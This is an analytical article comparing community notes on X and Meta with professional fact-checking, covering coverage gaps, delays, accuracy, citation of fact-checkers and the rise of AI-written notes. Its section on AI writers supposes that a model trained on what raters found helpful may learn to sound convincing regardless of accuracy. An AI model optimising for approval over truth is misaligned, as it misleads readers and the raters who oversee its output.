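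Crowd notes can outnumber fact-checks and still appear on only 3.0% of the false Instagram posts that AFP checked. AFP looks for claims that are spreading or could do harm, so its posts are not a random sample of false posts on Instagram. If they were, notes would have covered about 3% of all false posts and fact-checkers, at half the volume, about 1.5%, so both would have missed nearly all of them. The AFP-checked posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that the claims that matter most are the ones that go without notes.

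The two kinds of label also have different effects. Under the old programme, Meta showed posts that fact-checkers had rated false to fewer people. It did not do this for posts with community notes, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025). So twice as many labels may not prevent more views of false posts. The comparison also depends on whether Meta counted the copies of fact-checked posts that it labelled automatically.

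Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. Many added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Such notes can be accurate, but they don't increase the number of false claims covered.

An AI model classified 1,669 of the notes, about a quarter, as political. Mantzarlis reviewed 5% of its classifications and agreed with 90% of those. If 10% of all the classifications were wrong, all in the same direction, the true share of political notes could be as low as 16% or as high as 36%.

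Volunteers can write notes on false posts by politicians, which Meta used to forbid its fact-checking partners from flagging. Some notes corrected politicians' claims, though relatively few did.

### How long a correction takes

Notes on X usually take hours to appear. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism studied false posts about the Israel-Hamas war and found that notes on posts from the first week of November 2023 took a median of just over five hours to appear. Bloomberg found a typical delay of seven hours in the two weeks after the 7 October attack. Augenstein and colleagues cite an average of 15.5 hours. These figures are compatible, because a few very late notes can raise an average well above the median, and some notes in ProPublica's study took more than two days.

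The delay limits what a good note can achieve. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If a post has already had 70% of the reposts it would otherwise get, a note with that effect prevents only 14% of the total (0.46 × 30%). If the post has had 30%, the note prevents 32% (0.46 × 70%).

Professional fact-checks are often late too. Augenstein and colleagues point out that most of the engagement with a false claim typically comes before fact-checkers publish. Their review finds mixed evidence on whether crowds are faster than experts. In one study, 20 to 30 laypeople with different political views could reach accurate verdicts before experts did, but in another the crowd was faster in less than 6% of cases.

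Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers timed. Zhao and Naaman measured how fast volunteers responded to requests, and a group of laypeople can reach a verdict quickly when someone gives them a claim and asks for an answer. On X, somebody has to notice the post and write a note, and then raters who usually disagree have to support it, so readers may not see the answer until long after the crowd knows it.

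### How accurate published notes are

The best direct evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA by Matthew Allen and colleagues (not the Allen of the headline experiment). Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that medical professionals in the study judged 205 notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them accurate. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between 94% and 99%.

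The result is impressive, and domain experts were the right people to judge these notes. But the study covers only one subject, for which health agencies and medical journals provide plenty of evidence. Accuracy could be lower for breaking news or political claims, where the facts are harder to establish. The study also doesn't show how many false vaccine posts had no note.

The filter probably explains much of the high accuracy. X publishes about one note in ten, so the accuracy of published notes is not the accuracy of everything the crowd writes. For example, X was testing "collaborative" notes, which an AI system and users edit together. One such note about the Los Angeles mayoral election, on a post with 2.9 million views, was misleading because the system confirmed that screenshots of the vote count were real but did not check whether they were evidence of fraud. According to DiResta's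 *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the note was later corrected, and the misleading version never got enough support to appear. The rule that kept it from appearing also blocked accurate notes about the election.

Withholding a bad note doesn't always keep it from spreading. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken AI-written note about footage of a "No Kings" protest. People shared screenshots of the note before raters had finished judging it.

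### How much notes depend on fact-checkers

Few notes cite professional fact-checkers directly. Stewart and colleagues searched the notes they studied for links to 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network and found them in 3.2%. They also cite Borenstein and colleagues (2025), who found links to fact-checkers in at least 5% of English-language notes and 7% of the published ones, and Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), who found that 3.34% of all links led to fact-checkers. These figures are far below the earlier estimate that a third of notes cite a fact-checking source, probably because researchers define such sources differently.

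X publishes notes more often when they cite fact-checkers. In Stewart's data, it published 12.7% of these notes, compared with 8.1% of other notes. A report by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita similarly found that X published 12% of notes that cited a fact-check, compared with 8.3% of all notes.

Posts that attract fact-checkers may also attract more raters, which would help any note on them. One way to allow for this is to compare only notes that got a clear verdict. Raters found 12.7% of the notes citing fact-checkers helpful and 1.2% unhelpful, compared with 8.1% and 3.8% of the others. Among notes with a verdict, 91% of those citing fact-checkers (12.7/13.9) were therefore rated helpful, compared with 68% of the others (8.1/11.9). This suggests the advantage doesn't come only from getting more ratings, although people who cite fact-checkers may also write better notes in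 other ways.

The pattern varies a great deal by language.

| Language | Notes citing a certified fact-checker | Published, if they cite one | Published, all notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 3.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Portuguese | 3.4% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| French | 5.3% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 25.2% | 11.6% |
| Turkish | 2.1% | 26.0% | 16.5% |
| Italian | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.0% |

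Although Italian notes cited fact-checkers most often, the citations did not improve their results. Only 24% of those citations were to organisations that publish mainly in Italian, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because Japanese notes also relied heavily on foreign sources and did very well. The Italian difference amounts to about four notes and could easily be due to chance.

Much of the crowd's dependence on fact-checkers doesn't show up in direct links. A volunteer may learn from a fact-check that a video is old and then link to the original video, or may cite a newspaper that repeats a fact-checker's findings. The dependence measured by direct links alone is small. If notes that cited fact-checkers had been published only as often as other notes, X would have published about 990 fewer notes over the ten months, less than 2% of the total. The dependence also varies by claim.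 Miller and colleagues cite Borenstein's finding that notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers.

For new rumours, somebody has to find out what happened, for example by phoning the polling station, and more volunteers or better software can't replace that work. DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI system that drafts notes about them. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the system often has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes what an official has already said. Sometimes no official has said anything yet, and DiResta points out that election officials are too busy on election day to answer every rumour.

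Augenstein and colleagues call the choice between community notes and fact-checkers a "false dichotomy". Several of them work for fact-checking organisations and so have an interest in the answer, but the evidence supports their view. Professionals produce some of the evidence that volunteers use, and volunteers write notes on many posts that professionals would never reach.

A platform that drops fact-checkers can weaken its own crowd notes. Stewart and colleagues report that Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations in 2024. In a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, 30% of organisations expected to publish less if Meta ended its partnerships, and 8% thought they might close. Fact-checking in small languages is most at risk, since 24 of these languages have only one certified organisation.

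Fact-checking projects do not seem to have closed in large numbers yet. Ryan counts 437 active projects in 2026, close to the 439 that Augenstein's team gives for May 2024. But Meta still pays for fact-checks outside the United States, and a project can stay open while producing much less.

### Notes written by AI

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. These accounts use AI models to find posts, research them and propose notes for people to rate. Within a year, AI systems were writing most of the notes that readers saw.

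| Period | AI writers | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Eight accounts | 5–10% of public notes each day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 accounts | 7.4% of proposed notes |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight accounts | 50.3% of public notes |
| June 2026 | X's own system | 41% of proposed notes, 52% of published ones |
| September 2026 | Six accounts run by X | 55% of published notes |

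The figures come, in order, from Columbia Journalism Review; the R Street Institute; Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026); Miller and colleagues; and DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman (2026) in *Briefing*.

Estimates of how often raters accept these notes vary widely. The R Street Institute found that X published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones. DiResta and colleagues counted deleted notes as well, and found that X's own accounts succeeded only about 9% of the time. X's system withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, which can inflate a success rate that leaves them out. If a system proposes 100 notes, gets nine published and deletes 50 of the rest, its success rate is 9% with the deleted notes and 18% without them. X's system also now searches larger sets of posts, fewer of which clearly need a note, and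 this could also have lowered the rate.

AI writers use raters' time more efficiently than human writers. R Street calculated that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each published note, compared with 908 for human writers. X's system produced 52% of published notes in June with 22% of the ratings. This is an advantage because many notes fail for lack of ratings.

The advantage in speed is smaller, because faster writing does little to shorten the time spent noticing posts and rating notes. X's system submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. But AI writers learn about posts from lists that X compiles when users request a note or ask its AI assistant Grok whether something is true, and the typical post in the largest list is already about three hours old. R Street also found that AI-written and human-written notes took about equally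 long to get a verdict (medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours, respectively).

X's staff describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a published note in June, 42% had no human proposal, and the number of notes published per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Their figures also suggest that human output fell by at least 16%. For every 100 notes published per day before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. X's AI accounts wrote 55% of these, which leaves 84 for everyone else, including other AI writers. The estimate is approximate because the periods behind the 86% and 55% figures do not match exactly. Some volunteers may have stopped because an AI note was already there, while others might have left anyway.

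AI writers may also leave the hardest gaps in coverage unfilled. X's system predicts which posts will get a published note and skips most of the others in the largest list. Its predictions are based on past outcomes, so it probably skips posts on subjects where the two sides rarely agree. A plausible falsehood that nobody questions doesn't reach the lists at all.

High approval doesn't mean the notes are accurate, either. X trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful. This should make the notes clearer and better sourced, but it could also teach the model to sound convincing whether or not it is accurate. The JAMA study came out before X allowed AI writers, so its 97% figure does not apply to them. The obvious next step is for experts to review a random sample of AI-written notes in the same way.

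When a few AI systems write most of the notes, mistakes in those notes also become less independent. Suppose ten people research a video separately, and each has a 30% chance of missing that it is several years old. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If one AI system drafts all ten notes, that chance can stay close to 30%, because the drafts come from the same model and often the same search results. Raters can reject a bad note, but they have no better one to choose if every proposed note contains the same mistake.

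A small minority of human authors has long written a large share of the published notes, but they were different people with different sources. X's six accounts all draw on two versions of Grok, and other AI models that X has customised help to filter their drafts. Some users also rely on Grok directly. In the Los Angeles case, DiResta found notes that defended the fraud claim by citing an answer from Grok that the post was correct, though raters rejected them.

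X's control over the notes is also a concern, because by October it was clear that the company ran most of the successful accounts. In May, Indicator had thought that power over the notes was passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Twitter had created the programme partly so that the company would not decide what counted as misinformation. Miller and colleagues, who all work for X, reply that its system uses only the public interface, faces the same limits as other AI writers and depends on human raters for publication. This is true, but X still influences which corrections raters consider. It can also use Grok and data from X for free, while outsiders have to pay. X's position is more awkward because its owner, Elon Musk, had promoted at least four of the false midterm claims on NewsGuard's list, and none of his posts had a note.

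### The Oversight Board's advice to Meta

On 9 September 2026, Meta announced tests of crowd notes in Latin America, where it hopes to drop fact-checkers eventually. The next day, its Oversight Board urged it not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The Board, which Meta funds but which reviews its decisions with some independence, argued that notes often rely on fact-checks and that replacing fact-checkers could contribute to real-world harm. It had earlier warned about the risks of introducing notes in politically polarised countries and during tense elections, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. AFP takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme, so it has its own interest in the outcome.

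Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. When it ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Fact-checkers reject this, and the evidence on political lean does not settle the dispute.

The Board's advice is sound, although the small overlap with AFP supports it better than the argument about reliance does. Only about 3% of Spanish-language notes on X link to a certified fact-checker, so ending the programme would not directly remove a source from most of them. But if notes in Latin America miss as many fact-checked posts as they do on Instagram in the United States, ending it would leave nearly all of those posts without a correction. There may well be enough Spanish-speaking volunteers to keep notes going.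 They wrote more notes on X than speakers of any language except English, and X published 9.2% of them, a slightly higher share than in English. But they could write many notes without choosing the claims that fact-checkers would have chosen.

Meta is well placed to test this because both systems are running in the same countries. It could measure how many fact-checked posts also get a note, which correction comes first, and how often experts find the notes accurate. Outside researchers would need the data to check the results. The Board said in March that Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's, but Mantzarlis reports that by November Meta's public dashboard linked to only about 40 recent notes. He could collect the full month of American notes only because the dashboard exposed a larger data feed, which did not include the notes from Latin America.
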